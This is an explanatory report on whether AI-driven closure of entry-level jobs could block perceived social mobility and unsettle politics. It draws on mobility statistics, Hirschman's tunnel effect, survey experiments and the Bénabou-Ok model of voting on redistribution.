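# Perceived blocked mobility and political stability in a highly automated economy

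## What blocked mobility means and how it might unsettle politics

Social mobility is movement between economic or social positions, within a working life or between parents and children. Blocked mobility is the inability to advance despite effort or qualifications, and perceived blocked mobility is the belief that advancement is blocked in this way. Social scientists study the belief because people who expect to rise, or expect their children to, may put up with inequality that they would otherwise resent. If the expectation fails, they may want different policies, vote for different parties or stop accepting the political order. The subject has become more urgent because AI systems can now do much of the routine office work that employers used to give to beginners.

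A hypothetical computer science graduate paid her way through university by working in a supermarket. She applies for several hundred junior programming jobs, gets none of them, and stays at the supermarket. Her income is the same as it was a year ago, when she thought of the job as a stopgap, but she now expects to be doing it at forty. Real graduates are in similar positions. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) describes two US Census Bureau papers that trace graduates of these majors into restaurants and shops. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Jacqueline Kline, who has a master's degree, has done several internships and has sent more than 500 applications, speaks of doing everything she can and "feeling like that's not enough".

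Blocked mobility differs from poverty, inequality, job insecurity and downward mobility. Poverty is a present lack of resources, and the graduate's wages may well cover her rent and food. Inequality describes the whole distribution of income, which her disappointment does not change. Job insecurity is the risk of losing one's current job, and hers may be safe for decades. Downward mobility means ending up in a lower position than one's parents, or than one held before. She never held a higher position, and if her parents also worked in shops, she has not fallen below them. If they were engineers, she would be both downwardly mobile and blocked. Statistics on income, poverty and unemployment would show no change in her life.

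### Absolute and relative mobility

Absolute mobility concerns whether people end up better off than their parents were, whatever happens to everyone else. Relative mobility concerns how far people's rank in society depends on their parents' rank. A society can have a great deal of one and none of the other, as an example with five imaginary families shows.

| Family | Parents' income | Child's income | Parents' rank | Child's rank |
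|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $30,000 | 5th | 5th |
| B | $40,000 | $60,000 | 4th | 4th |
| C | $60,000 | $90,000 | 3rd | 3rd |
| D | $80,000 | $120,000 | 2nd | 2nd |
| E | $100,000 | $150,000 | 1st | 1st |

Suppose there are five families, and every child grows up to earn 50% more than their parents. Absolute mobility is 100%, but relative mobility is zero because the families' income ranking has not changed. If the economy had not grown and the children had been randomly assigned the five parental incomes, relative mobility would have been high, but a family could have risen only if another fell.

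Researchers often express relative mobility as the slope between parents' and children's income ranks. Corinth and Larrimore (2026), in *Has Generational Progress Stalled?*, cite an estimate from US tax records that children whose parents ranked 10 percentile points higher in the income distribution ranked, on average, 3.4 points higher as adults. If ranks were as rigid as those in the table, the children's gap would be the full 10 points.

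A highly automated economy, in which machines and software do most paid work, could come to resemble the table. The economist Trammell explains why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. At present, production needs both workers and machines. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. In developed countries, the owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40% of income. Once machines can work without people, additional machines stay useful however many there are. The return on capital then no longer falls as it accumulates, and the owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

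A person's rank would then depend on what they own, and increasingly on what they inherited. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Today, founders and early employees of new companies become richer than some people with older fortunes, but Trammell expects this "wealth churn" to end when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people own and pass down.

None of this guarantees high absolute mobility. Even if output grew very fast, people without capital would share in the growth only through transfers, public services or capital they acquired. If they did share in it, every child might live better than their parents did, while hardly anyone could overtake others by working. The forecast also depends on full automation. Trammell notes that as long as some important goods and services still need human labour, demand for that labour could soar and workers'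 share of income could even rise.

### The long fall in American absolute mobility

The best-known estimates of absolute mobility come from *The fading American dream* (Chetty, Grusky and colleagues, 2017). They measure the share of children whose family income at about age 30, adjusted for inflation, at least matched their parents' at about the same age. That share fell from 92% for Americans born in 1940 to 50% for those born in 1984.

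No large data set links parents to children for the older cohorts, so the researchers split the calculation in two. They took the distribution of incomes in each generation from census and household survey data. From tax records covering more than 10 million parent-child pairs, they calculated a copula, a grid showing how often each parental income rank occurs with each rank among the children. These records covered only children born from 1980 onwards, so the researchers first applied the same grid to every earlier cohort. They then dropped that assumption and searched for the grids that would produce the highest and lowest possible mobility, requiring only that children of richer parents not tend to do worse than children of poorer parents. The mobility estimate for the 1940 cohort still lay between 84 and 98%.

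The range is so narrow because incomes grew so much. A child born in 1940 to parents at the 80th percentile only had to reach the 14th percentile of their own generation to match their parents' income, while a child born in 1980 to parents at the same percentile had to reach the 74th. The share of children who earned more than their parents fell least among the children of the poor, from 94% to 70% at the 10th percentile of parental income. In the middle of the distribution, it fell from 93% to 45%.

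Tax data show that relative mobility, measured by the link between parents' and children's ranks, stayed roughly stable for Americans born between 1971 and 1984, even though absolute mobility was mostly still falling across those birth years. The National Academies' *Economic and Social Mobility* (2025) finds that US relative mobility is lower than in other affluent democracies, but that the evidence on its longer-term trend is inconclusive. It also reports that absolute mobility has declined in other wealthy countries.

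Later work has revised the estimated level of absolute mobility more than its downward trend. Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, extended the series in Civitas' *The American Dream Is Not a Coin Flip* (2025). By the original method, absolute mobility at age 30 fell to 49% in 2019 and recovered to 57% in 2023. Winship then compared people with their parents at age 40, adjusted for shrinking family size and used a price index that shows less inflation, which raised the 2023 figure to 72%, still 20 points below 1979. Chetty and colleagues had also found 72% for the 1984 cohort when they combined several such adjustments, compared with 96% for the 1940 cohort. An American child's chance of out-earning their parents has therefore fallen under each of these methods, but the claim that it is now even depends heavily on which method is used.

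The cause of the decline in absolute mobility is more contested. Chetty and colleagues calculated that mobility for the 1980 cohort would have risen to only 62% with mid-century growth rates and today's income distribution, but to 80% with actual growth and the 1940 cohort's income distribution. *Was Rising Inequality Behind Falling Absolute Mobility?* (2022) reanalysed the same data and found nearly the reverse, with 81% from faster growth and 57% from lower inequality. If AI brings rapid growth whose gains go mainly to the richest, the reanalysis implies a large recovery in absolute mobility, while the original estimates imply a modest one. Neither simulation covers inequality as extreme as the inequality Trammell describes.

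Corinth and Larrimore compare the incomes of whole generations at ages 36 to 40, after taxes and transfers, instead of comparing children with their own parents. The median Millennial (born 1981 to 1996) had a household income 20% above that of the previous generation, compared with gains of 16% for Generation X and 26% for the Baby Boomers. Millennials under 30 had also made progress, but largely by relying more on their parents, so a young adult's household income can rise without the young adult getting closer to a career.

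### How surveys measure perceived mobility

People's beliefs about their chances are distinct from their actual chances, and survey results depend a good deal on how the question is asked. *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso, 2018) uses the most exact instrument, a picture of two ladders shown to people in France, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The picture represents the country as 500 families in five equal groups, from poorest to richest. Respondents write down how many of 100 children from the poorest group will end up in each of the five groups as adults, and their answers must add up to 100. Researchers can compare these numbers with measured mobility to see how far the public misjudges it.

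The ladder measures beliefs about society in terms of rank, while many opinion polls measure them in absolute terms. In a 2022 Gallup poll that Corinth and Larrimore cite, 42% of Americans expected today's youth to have a better life than their parents, down from 71% in 1999. *As America nears its 250th* (Riccardi, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which roughly half of Americans said the American Dream is no longer true.

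Survey answers can be more positive when people are asked about themselves. When the Federal Reserve asked adults in 2023 to compare their finances with their parents' at the same age, 49% of Millennials and 51% of Generation Z said they were better off, and 21 to 22% said about the same. Excluding those who answered "about the same", as Winship does when comparing polls, raises the Millennial figure to about 62%.

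The gap may exist partly because people know their own finances first-hand but learn about the country's mostly through news and conversation. Another possible reason is the difference between judging the present and predicting the future. Peck and Talev (2026), in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, report a Harvard poll that asked Americans aged 18 to 29 about their own prospects. Those who expected to be worse off than their parents slightly outnumbered those who expected to be better off.

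The supermarket graduate might truthfully tell the Federal Reserve that she earns more than her parents did at 22, and tell Gallup that young people in general will do fine. Neither answer would show that she thinks she can no longer move up herself. Alesina and colleagues came closer to that belief when they asked some respondents about the chances of poor children who work very hard at school and in their jobs, but this was still a question about other people's children. The difference also matters politically, because someone who thinks society is closed has a complaint about the system, while someone who has given up only on their own prospects may blame bad luck or themselves.

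### Four political outcomes

Accounts of blocked mobility need separate evidence for at least four outcomes, but they often treat discontent and upheaval as points on a single scale.

Support for redistribution means favoring taxes, transfers and public services that narrow differences in income or opportunity. Good surveys measure it by asking respondents to make trade-offs. Alesina and colleagues asked people to set tax rates for four income groups that would raise the government's current revenue, and to divide a fixed budget among six kinds of spending. They also asked whether people wanted more help for poor children if higher taxes or cuts elsewhere would pay for it.

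Votes for radical parties are actions rather than opinions, and election returns record them. Radical parties stand to the left or right of the established ones and reject much of the existing political or economic order. Many are populist, meaning they set a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. A voter can want more redistribution and stay with an established left-wing party, or choose the radical right without wanting more redistribution. Findings about opinions and votes can also differ. Alesina and colleagues mention a US study by George (2017) that found no relationship between social mobility and views on redistribution, but a significant effect on voting Republican.

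Protest and political violence take place outside elections. Both require people to act together and accept some risk, but a peaceful march is very different from a riot.

A regime breaks down when a revolution, a coup or some other unconstitutional change ends the political order. Political stability means that the order persists without large-scale unrest or violence, so a government that loses an election and leaves office does not indicate instability. A country may have huge protests and keep its constitution, and a few officers can overthrow a government without mass unrest.

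### The argument in four steps

The case that AI could unsettle politics by blocking mobility rests on four premises, and different evidence would count against each.

1. AI closes entry-level jobs, the jobs open to people with little experience in which they acquire the skills for the next one. It would count against this if junior hiring began to fall before the technology arrived, or held up in the firms that use AI most. Economists make both objections in the NPR report. David Deming of Harvard dates the decline to about six months before the release of ChatGPT and suspects remote work, and Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago points out that heavy users of AI are hiring more than anyone else. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, working from payroll data, thinks AI is part of the story.

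2. People conclude that they cannot advance. The premise would fail if young workers in the affected occupations took the setback for a temporary one, or saw another way up. Some students seem to be looking for one. Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 8.4% in the year to spring 2026, and a student who changes subject has presumably not given up on a career.

3. That belief lowers their tolerance of inequality. Behind this premise stands what the economist Albert Hirschman called the tunnel effect, the satisfaction people take in others' advance while they expect their own turn to come. Experiments that made people more pessimistic about mobility without making them any less accepting of inequality would count against it. Views on redistribution are an imperfect test, because a person may resent inequality and still not trust the government to reduce it.

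4. Lower tolerance changes politics. Here the contrary evidence would be a hardening of attitudes that left votes, protest and regimes as they were, or a swing to radical parties among voters whose view of inequality had not changed. A finding about one of the four outcomes does not settle the others.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true of enough of the same people. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%. But the later premises do not strictly depend on the first. In a 2026 survey by the jobs site ZipRecruiter, cited by NPR, 47% of recent graduates said that AI had already affected hiring in their field. They can vote based on that belief even if Deming is right about remote work.

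## Why people tolerate inequality while they expect to advance

Hirschman described the tunnel effect while trying to explain why countries that seemed to be developing well had fallen into civil war. His main examples were Nigeria and Pakistan. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) argues that people may accept widening inequality in the early stages of growth, but only if they expect the gap to narrow later, and that there will be trouble if it does not.

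### The two-lane tunnel

A driver is stuck in the left lane of a tunnel where both lanes go the same way. Neither lane is moving, and she cannot see far ahead. When the right lane starts to move, she cheers up even though she is still stuck, because she thinks the jam has broken and her lane will be next. If only the right lane keeps moving, she begins to suspect foul play. Eventually she and the drivers around her become angry enough to cross the double line.

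People's contentment depends partly on the income they expect, but most know little about what that income will be. A cousin's or neighbour's advance gives them some evidence. Economists and sociologists had long held that another person's advance makes those left behind feel worse. Hirschman accepted that envy is powerful, but he thought good news about one's own prospects could outweigh it for a time.

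One of his examples was a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half the respondents said their situation had worsened over the previous five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Most still said industrial growth had benefited people like them, mainly citing jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found. The survey fits the argument well, but it cannot show how the same people would have felt if nobody they knew had found work.

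The driver can become angry without any new event, because she has waited too long while the right lane kept moving as before. In this respect Hirschman's argument differs from the J-curve theory of revolution, in which a sudden downturn after a long rise sets off the revolt. It also means that a government may get no warning, since the years before people lose patience are easy ones.

Hirschman used the same idea to reinterpret a 1944 survey of American soldiers. Men in the Air Corps, where promotion was common, were more frustrated about promotion than men in the Military Police, where it was rare. The survey became key evidence for the theory of relative deprivation, the sense of having less than a comparison group or less than one was led to expect. Hirschman suspected that the Air Corps promotions had raised morale earlier in the war and that the researchers surveyed the men after their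 hope had faded, but he had no earlier survey to check this against.

### Rothschild's model

Rothschild divides society into people of type A, who are stuck, and people of type B, who may advance. In slightly simplified notation, A's well-being is

U = V(a, b, f)

where *a* is A's present income, *b* is B's present income, *f* is the future income that A expects, and V is the function that combines them. A is better off when *a* or *f* rises. The effect of a small increase in B's income has two parts:

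∂U/∂b = ∂V/∂b + (∂V/∂f) × (∂f/∂b)

The first part, ∂V/∂b, is A's direct feeling about B's gain, which is negative if A is envious. The second part is the effect of the information A takes from that gain. It equals the change in A's expected income when B's income rises (∂f/∂b) times the value A places on expected income (∂V/∂f). The tunnel effect exists when ∂f/∂b is positive, and A feels better overall when the second part is larger than the envy. An envious person can therefore be glad of a neighbour's pay rise, and a kind person can dread it if they take it as a bad sign for their own income.

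Under some conditions everyone may even prefer an unequal distribution. Suppose A has no direct feelings about B's income, cares equally about present and future income, and expects to earn the average of their two current incomes in the future. A dollar given to A then adds 1.5 units to A's well-being, 1 for the present and 0.5 for the future. A dollar given to B adds 0.5 units to A's well-being. If there are N people like A for every B, a government could give each A one dollar or give all N dollars to B. People like A prefer the second option once N exceeds 3. If A puts 90% of the weight on A's own income when forecasting, N must exceed 19. Hirschman regarded this result as a curiosity, but it shows how much tolerance of inequality can depend on how people form expectations.

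Rothschild's second model adds time. A's income stays flat while B's grows, and A gradually stops believing that B's growth is a guide to the future. With well-being now depending on the logarithms of the three incomes, its change after *t* years is

g × t × (q + r × k × exp(−d × t))

Here *g* is the growth rate of B's income, *q* is A's direct feeling about it (negative for envy), *r* is the value A places on expected income, *k* is the initial weight A's forecast gives to B's income, and *d* is the rate at which that weight fades. The table uses invented values of 5% for *g*, −0.2 for *q*, 1 for *r* × *k*, and 10% a year for *d*. The last three columns are multiplied by 100.

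| Year | B's income as a multiple of A's | Gain from hope | Loss from envy | Net change for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 11.1 | 3.0 | +8.1 |
| 6 | 1.35 | 16.5 | 6.0 | +10.5 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 18.4 | 10.0 | +8.4 |
| 16 | 2.23 | 16.2 | 16.0 | +0.2 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 13.5 | 20.0 | −6.5 |

A's well-being peaks after about six years and falls below its starting level after about sixteen, although A's income never changes and B's growth never slows. Doubling the growth rate would double the figures in the last three columns but leave both dates unchanged, so in this model faster growth increases A's early gain in well-being without making it last longer. If A felt no envy, well-being would peak at year ten and then gradually return towards its starting level.

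The equations describe disappointment, which is milder than the driver's fury. A becomes an enemy of the existing order only if A also concludes that B got ahead unfairly, and the model has no term for that judgment.

### When others' success gives hope

People take another group's progress as a sign that they will advance too only if they can imagine joining that group. Hirschman therefore expected little tolerance of inequality in countries where growth mainly benefits one ethnic, religious or regional group. Those outside it will suspect exploitation almost from the start. He thought Nigeria and Pakistan should never have chosen a path that widened inequality.

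A war or revolution that a whole nation has lived through can make its people more tolerant of inequality. Mexicans had fought a revolution against one kind of inequality, and Hirschman thought this made them unusually patient with the new kinds that followed. But the longer people tolerate a widening gap, the more there is to be angry about when they lose hope of advancing, so he concluded that homogeneous countries may be more prone to violent conflict unless their leaders act in time. He called this a purely deductive claim and left it to historians to test.

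People's tolerance of inequality also depends on how they explain others' success. If they think a neighbour's good fortune came from chance, they can hope to be lucky next time, but if they suspect favouritism, they have no reason to be pleased even at first. Hirschman thought the effect of attributing success to merit was unclear, because those left behind might defer to the winners, envy them or work harder.

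Later research places more emphasis on merit. *Misperceiving economic success* (2025) reports a large US survey experiment in which economic rewards changed people's beliefs about whether success comes from effort or luck, and those beliefs affected how much inequality they accepted. People who believe in merit may accept a gap that they never expect to close, whereas a lottery can keep everyone hopeful even if nobody thinks the winner deserved the money.

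### When others' gains or losses are a warning

The tunnel effect also works in reverse. In a recession, a man who keeps his job while his neighbour loses hers worries that he will be next, and rarely enjoys being richer by comparison.

Hirschman expected this warning to be weaker than the corresponding hope, drawing on psychological experiments about how onlookers explain accidents. Onlookers tend to look for something the victim did wrong, which reassures them that the same thing cannot happen to them. They attribute another person's lucky break to chance, which lets them hope for one of their own. A programmer who hears that a colleague has lost his job to AI may decide that the colleague was never very good at it. That is harder when the victim is very like the onlooker, as when a graduate with good marks sees classmates with the same marks fail to find work.

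People can also fear other people's gains. The anthropologist George Foster found that many peasant communities believed there was only a limited amount of wealth, so one family's rise suggested that the others would soon be poorer. Apparent envy may then be worry about an actual loss. Hirschman thought that people without experience of sustained growth could easily respond to others' gains with either hope or fear, and that this was one reason social conflict is so hard to forecast.

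### When both groups are discontented

People who are advancing are not always happy either. Those who have recently become rich often find that older elites refuse to accept them, or that discrimination blocks any further rise. They may stay hostile to the existing order for years before they accept it. Meanwhile, those left behind are losing hope and becoming hostile.

The two changes can happen at different times. If the newly rich settle in first, they support the existing order while the people left behind are still hopeful. If the people left behind lose hope first, both groups oppose the order at the same time. Hirschman saw a large potential for upheaval in the second case and suggested that it might qualify as a theory of revolution.

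Carol Graham and Stefano Pettinato found some evidence of the discontented risers in Peru and Russia. They used the name "frustrated achievers" for people whose incomes had risen but who said their economic situation had got worse. Some of these people may only have been recovering from an unusually bad year. For Hirschman's scenario to occur, the frustrated achievers would also have to turn against the political order at the same time as the poor.

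### Evidence from Russia and China

Russia in the 1990s was a good test because inequality rose sharply and people's circumstances changed quickly. Senik (2004), in *When information dominates comparison*, followed 4,685 Russians from 1994 to 2000 and estimated a reference income for each person, the typical income of people with similar characteristics such as education, experience, occupation, region, age and sex. If envy dominated, a higher reference income should have made people less satisfied with their lives.

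Senik found that a rise in other people's income made people more satisfied. *Correlational findings*, in the World Database of Happiness, gives coefficients of 0.33 for reference income and 0.11 for the difference between a person's own income and the reference income. That difference shrinks when other people's income rises and the person's own does not, so if both figures come from a single equation, the net effect of others' income is 0.33 minus 0.11, or 0.22, which is still positive. The results were similar when Senik compared the same people over time.

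But reference income is also a good forecast of what a person with those qualifications can earn. An engineer may be more content when engineers' pay rises because her own skills have become more valuable, whether or not she has noticed other engineers doing well.

In *The "tunnel effect" in Russia before and after the 1998 crisis*, Selezneva (2008) repeated the analysis with the same Russian survey for the recession of 1994 to 1998 and the growth of 2000 to 2004. The tunnel effect appeared in both periods among men, but only in the growth years among women. Comparisons between households gave ambiguous results.

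*Who wants to redistribute?* (Ravallion and Lokshin, 1999) analyzes an October 1996 survey of about 7,000 Russian adults on whether the government must restrict the incomes of the rich. Some 72% agreed, including about 85% of the poorest tenth. Expectations mattered about as much as poverty. *Tolerance for Inequality* (Durongkaveroj, 2018), a review of research on the tunnel effect, reports that 84.5% of those who expected their welfare to fall over the next year agreed, compared with almost 50% of those who expected it to rise. Ravallion and Lokshin found that expecting a decline had the strongest effect among people who were currently well-off.

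This pattern fits Hirschman's argument, but a single survey cannot establish whether people's pessimism about their own future came before their support for the proposal. Supporters included Communist voters and people who thought the government did not care about them. Such people may have been pessimistic because they already disliked the new economy.

Results from elsewhere vary. Durongkaveroj describes a later study by Senik in which people tended to be more satisfied when others earned more in post-communist Eastern Europe, but less satisfied in Western Europe. This would make sense if Eastern Europeans saw others' gains as information about a changing economy, while Western Europeans already knew roughly where they stood. In a Chinese study of 30,255 people, greater inequality was associated with higher life satisfaction in rural areas but not in cities, perhaps because villagers expected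 urbanisation to reach them. Most of the cross-country studies in the review find that people are less satisfied where inequality is high. Durongkaveroj points out that many of these are poor tests of Hirschman's theory, because inequality can rise without any growth to give people hope.

### Experiments on beliefs about mobility

Surveys can't easily separate people's expectations from their temperament and politics, so psychologists have tried changing the expectations. Shariff, Wiwad and Aknin (2016), in *Income Mobility Breeds Tolerance for Income Inequality*, began by comparing countries. They measured immobility by how much of the income gap between fathers reappears between their sons. After controls for inequality, national income and personal characteristics, agreement that income differences are too large would be about 0.6 points higher in a country where half the gap persists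 than in one where a fifth does. The final analysis covered 19,669 people but only 19 countries, so a few unusual countries could change the estimate a good deal.

In one experiment, 521 Americans, spread evenly across five income groups, read one of two invented news articles. One claimed that most people would move to a different fifth of the income distribution within ten years, and the other that most would barely move. Participants spent a few minutes thinking about what this meant for their own future, then rated their agreement with statements such as "current inequality is unacceptable." On a seven-point scale, intolerance of inequality averaged 5.18 after the pessimistic article and 4.77 after the optimistic one, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even the more tolerant group disapproved of inequality on average.

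Day and Fiske (2017), in *Movin' on Up?*, measured more broadly whether people defend American society as fair and its political system as working properly. The articles they gave participants used real statistics from a Federal Reserve Bank study but varied the emphasis. In the last of their three experiments, one version stressed that 66% of children born in the poorest fifth go on to earn more than their parents, while the other stressed that 66% of these children never reach the middle range of incomes.

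| Experiment | Participants | Defence of the system after "low mobility" article | After "moderate mobility" article | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 195 | 3.17 | 3.87 | 0.60 |
| Study 2 | 492 | 3.36 | 3.87 | 0.41 |
| Study 3 | 141 | 3.19 | 4.28 | 0.93 |

In Study 2, a third group read no article, and its average of 3.61 fell between those of the other two. Neither of those two groups differed from it by a statistically significant amount, so the study shows a difference between the gloomy and reassuring articles more clearly than an effect of bad news alone. Two of the eight questions, including one on whether everyone has a fair shot at wealth, come close to asking about mobility itself, but the difference remained in all three experiments when Day and Fiske removed them.

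These experiments support the premise that beliefs about mobility affect tolerance of inequality, but they offer less support for the idea that people are patient because, like the driver in the tunnel, they expect their own turn. In the experiment by Shariff and colleagues, the effect seemed to come partly from people's hopes for their children and partly from the belief that they had earned their own position. Their hopes for themselves did not explain it, although the articles had barely changed those hopes. Day and Fiske's pessimistic article made people gloomier about their own chances, but a weaker belief that society rewards effort, rather than this gloom, accounted for the fall in their defence of the system. On this evidence, people who learn that mobility is low mainly conclude that society is less fair.

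Hirschman and the prospect of upward mobility (POUM) hypothesis both include people's hopes for their children. If the graduate working at the supermarket loses faith only in her own career, these experiments give little reason to expect her to turn against the system.

Some related findings have not replicated, which is a reason for caution. *Manipulating Subjective Socioeconomic Status and its Downstream (non) Effects* describes two preregistered studies (with plans fixed in advance) of 936 Americans, which repeated an earlier experiment that used false feedback to make people feel richer or poorer than others. The feedback changed how people saw their own status but had no detectable effect on their views of redistribution or their belief in social mobility. FORRT, an open-science organisation that catalogues replications, also lists failed replications of two papers on why people defend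 unequal systems: one Japanese replication of *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* and two replications of *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality*.

None of these repeats the mobility experiments themselves, whose main result has appeared in four separate samples from two research teams. But all four samples were American, and the researchers measured opinions soon after people read an article, while Hirschman's argument is about hopes that last for years.

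### Another lane or a private road

Suppose the owners and staff of AI companies become very rich while the supermarket graduate's applications go unanswered. Whether Hirschman's tunnel analogy applies to her depends on what she infers from their success about her own future.

A young graduate might see other people's gains from AI as a sign that she will soon advance too. The winners include people only a few years older than she is, some with the same degree. If a classmate gets a job at an AI company, she may think the industry will soon need many more people like her. Her parents may also be pleased if their pension fund holds shares in AI companies.

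But in Rio the growing factories were hiring the favela residents' friends. If the graduate believes that AI is keeping junior programmers out of work, the companies' success is bad news for her, and ∂f/∂b is negative in Rothschild's notation. She would then resemble Foster's villagers, who took a neighbour's gain as a sign that they would lose, and a government would have no early period of goodwill to use up.

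Two of Hirschman's other conditions also suggest that people may not tolerate inequality for long in a highly automated economy. He expected tolerance to fall when a few large firms come to dominate a capitalist economy, even if wealth becomes no more concentrated, because people start to see their exclusion as a product of the system rather than temporary bad luck. He also expected little tolerance where foreigners create or seize most of the new opportunities, which would apply to any country whose workers compete with foreign-owned AI systems.

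Members of the same family could differ in whether they expect to advance. A father who owns company shares may feel that he is getting ahead, while his daughter, who has only her labour to sell, sees no way to do so.

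## Why poorer voters may oppose redistribution, and when they stop

Hirschman's drivers had to guess whether their lane would move, but economists have also asked how people would vote if they knew their exact chances of advancing. The question grew out of efforts to explain why poorer voters in democracies may oppose redistribution.

According to census figures in Bénabou and Ok's *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (2001), the median American family had an income of $35,353 in 1990, while the mean was $42,652 because a few very large incomes raised it. If the government had taxed away all income and paid every family an equal share, and everybody had gone on working as before, the median family would have gained about $7,300, and well over half of all families would have gained something. American voters have never come close to choosing such a policy.

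The arithmetic is the same for smaller taxes. If the tax rate is τ and mean income is μ, a family with income y ends up with (1 − τ)y + τμ, which rises with τ whenever y is below μ. More unequal countries, where median income is further below the mean, should therefore redistribute more. But most of the studies that Bénabou (2000) discusses in *Income Distribution and the Social Contract* find no relationship between inequality and the share of national income spent on transfers, and among advanced countries the relationship is negative.

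There are several possible reasons. High taxes may discourage work and leave less to share out. Poorer people vote less often and give less money to campaigns. A third explanation is that they hope they or their descendants will become richer. In 1972 the presidential candidate George McGovern proposed very heavy estate taxes, and blue-collar workers protested. The economist Arthur Okun thought they wanted their children and grandchildren to have a chance at great wealth. Bénabou and Ok built a mathematical model of this idea, which is called the prospect of upward mobility (POUM) hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that people with below-average incomes oppose lasting redistribution because they expect above-average incomes later.

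### How below-average earners can expect above-average incomes

The argument holds only if the policy lasts, since a family that expects to be rich in twenty years has no reason to oppose a tax that will lapse next year. The family must also be fairly tolerant of risk, because redistribution protects people whose incomes fall. And it must expect to go from poorer than average to richer than average.

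It seems impossible for many people to meet that last condition at once. Incomes tend to move towards the mean, but this does not take a family past it. If every family closed half the gap between its income and the mean, one with $36,000 in a country with a mean of $42,000 would expect $39,000. And if some families below the mean expected to cross it while those above expected to stay there, the number of families above the mean would seem to have to grow forever.

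Bénabou and Ok showed that the condition can hold if expected future income is a concave function of present income, meaning that each extra dollar a family earns today adds less to its expected future income than the dollar before. An extra $10,000 may determine whether a poor family's child goes to university, but it makes little difference to the prospects of a millionaire's child.

For example, three families might have incomes of $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000, and their children might earn $35,000, $50,000 and $56,000 respectively. The poor family gains $15,000 and the rich family loses $24,000, so the mean falls from $50,000 to $47,000. The middle family's income stays at $50,000, which is now above the mean. If children's income rises evenly with parents' income between the poor and middle families, a family that started just below the mean at $45,000 would reach $47,500, just above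 the new mean.

In symbols, let f(y) be the income that a family with present income y can expect next period, and let E stand for the average over all families. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, states that if f is concave, and not simply a straight line, then

f(E[y]) > E[f(y)]

The left side is the income that a family at today's mean expects next period, and the right side is next period's mean. Such a family therefore expects to be above average, and so do some poorer families, down to a cutoff y\* where expected income equals next period's mean. Families between y\* and today's mean would gain from sharing this period's income but expect to lose from sharing next period's. If f were a straight line, the cutoff would be today's mean, and expectations about future income would not change anyone's vote. If f curved upwards, even some families above today's mean would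 expect to be below next period's.

The longer a tax will stay in force, the lower the cutoff usually is, because applying a concave function repeatedly makes it more curved.

A small chance of great wealth does not by itself give poorer voters a reason to oppose redistribution. In a lottery with one winner and equal odds, every player expects the average prize, so no player who cares only about the average would object to sharing the winnings. In the model, luck keeps incomes unequal. Without it, a concave f would bring all incomes together over the generations, and there would soon be no rich people to tax.

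### An example with three incomes

In Bénabou and Ok's example, each generation of a family earns $16,000, $36,000 or $91,000. The table shows the chances of moving between these incomes from one generation to the next.

| Present income | Share of families | Chance of $16,000 next | Chance of $36,000 next | Chance of $91,000 next | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 0% | $26,000 |
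| $36,000 | 44% | 38.5% | 30% | 31.5% | $45,625 |
| $91,000 | 23% | 0% | 60% | 40% | $58,000 |

Mean income is about $41,870, so the bottom and middle groups, 77% of families, are poorer than average and would gain from sharing this year's income. But a middle family's expected income is

0.385 × $16,000 + 0.3 × $36,000 + 0.315 × $91,000 = $45,625

which is above the mean. The middle and top groups together make up 67% of families, and they would vote against sharing the next generation's income. They would do so even if redistribution had no economic cost.

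Everyone in the example forecasts correctly. Middle-income parents know that more than two-thirds of their families will have children who earn less than the average, but the few children who reach $91,000 raise the expected income of every child in the group. In every generation, 67% of families have an expected income above the average, though only 23% end up earning more than the average. Moves up and down cancel out, so the three groups never change in size.

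The last column shows the concavity. Between $16,000 and $36,000, expected income rises by 98 cents per extra dollar of present income, but between $36,000 and $91,000 it rises by only about 23 cents. Though simple, the example also resembles the United States of 1990 fairly well. Its median and mean are both within about 2% of the census figures, and the correlation between the logarithms of parents' and children's incomes is 0.45, in the middle of the range of estimates that Bénabou and Ok cite, 0.35 to 0.55.

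### Blocking the way to the top

This report uses Bénabou and Ok's numbers to calculate what happens if mobility falls and inequality stays the same, a case they did not work through. Middle families now have half their original chance of rising to $91,000, top families have half their original chance of falling to $36,000, and those who would otherwise have moved stay where they are.

| | Original example | Exchange with the top halved |
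|---|---|---|
| Chance of rising from middle to top | 31.5% | 15.75% |
| Chance of falling from top to middle | 60% | 30% |
| Mean income | $41,870 | $41,870 |
| Expected income of a middle family | $45,625 | $36,960 |
| Expected income of a top family | $58,000 | $74,500 |
| Share who favour redistributing next period's income | 33% | 77% |

The three groups are still the same size and earn the same incomes, so a survey of one year's incomes would show no change. But middle families now expect to earn less than the mean, so they start to support redistribution. If the groups stay the same size, a middle family's expected income is $28,300 plus $55,000 times its chance of reaching the top, which equals the mean when that chance is about 24.7%. Two-thirds of families oppose redistribution when the chance is higher than this, and more than three-quarters support it when the chance is lower.

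Families vote according to what they believe their chance is. If middle families' true chance stayed at 31.5% but they came to think it was 20%, they would switch just as they would if mobility had really fallen. If their true chance fell to 15.75% and they didn't notice, they would keep voting as before.

In this example, middle families come to favour redistribution for good only if rich families keep their places as well as shut others out. Suppose the chance of rising halves but top families keep falling at the old rate. Middle families at first expect less than the average and favour redistribution. But over the generations the top group shrinks to about 13% of families, and the average drops to about $35,500. Middle families, still on $36,000, are then slightly richer than average and oppose redistribution again. An economy that closed junior jobs but also ruined established fortunes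 quickly might therefore not produce a lasting change of sides.

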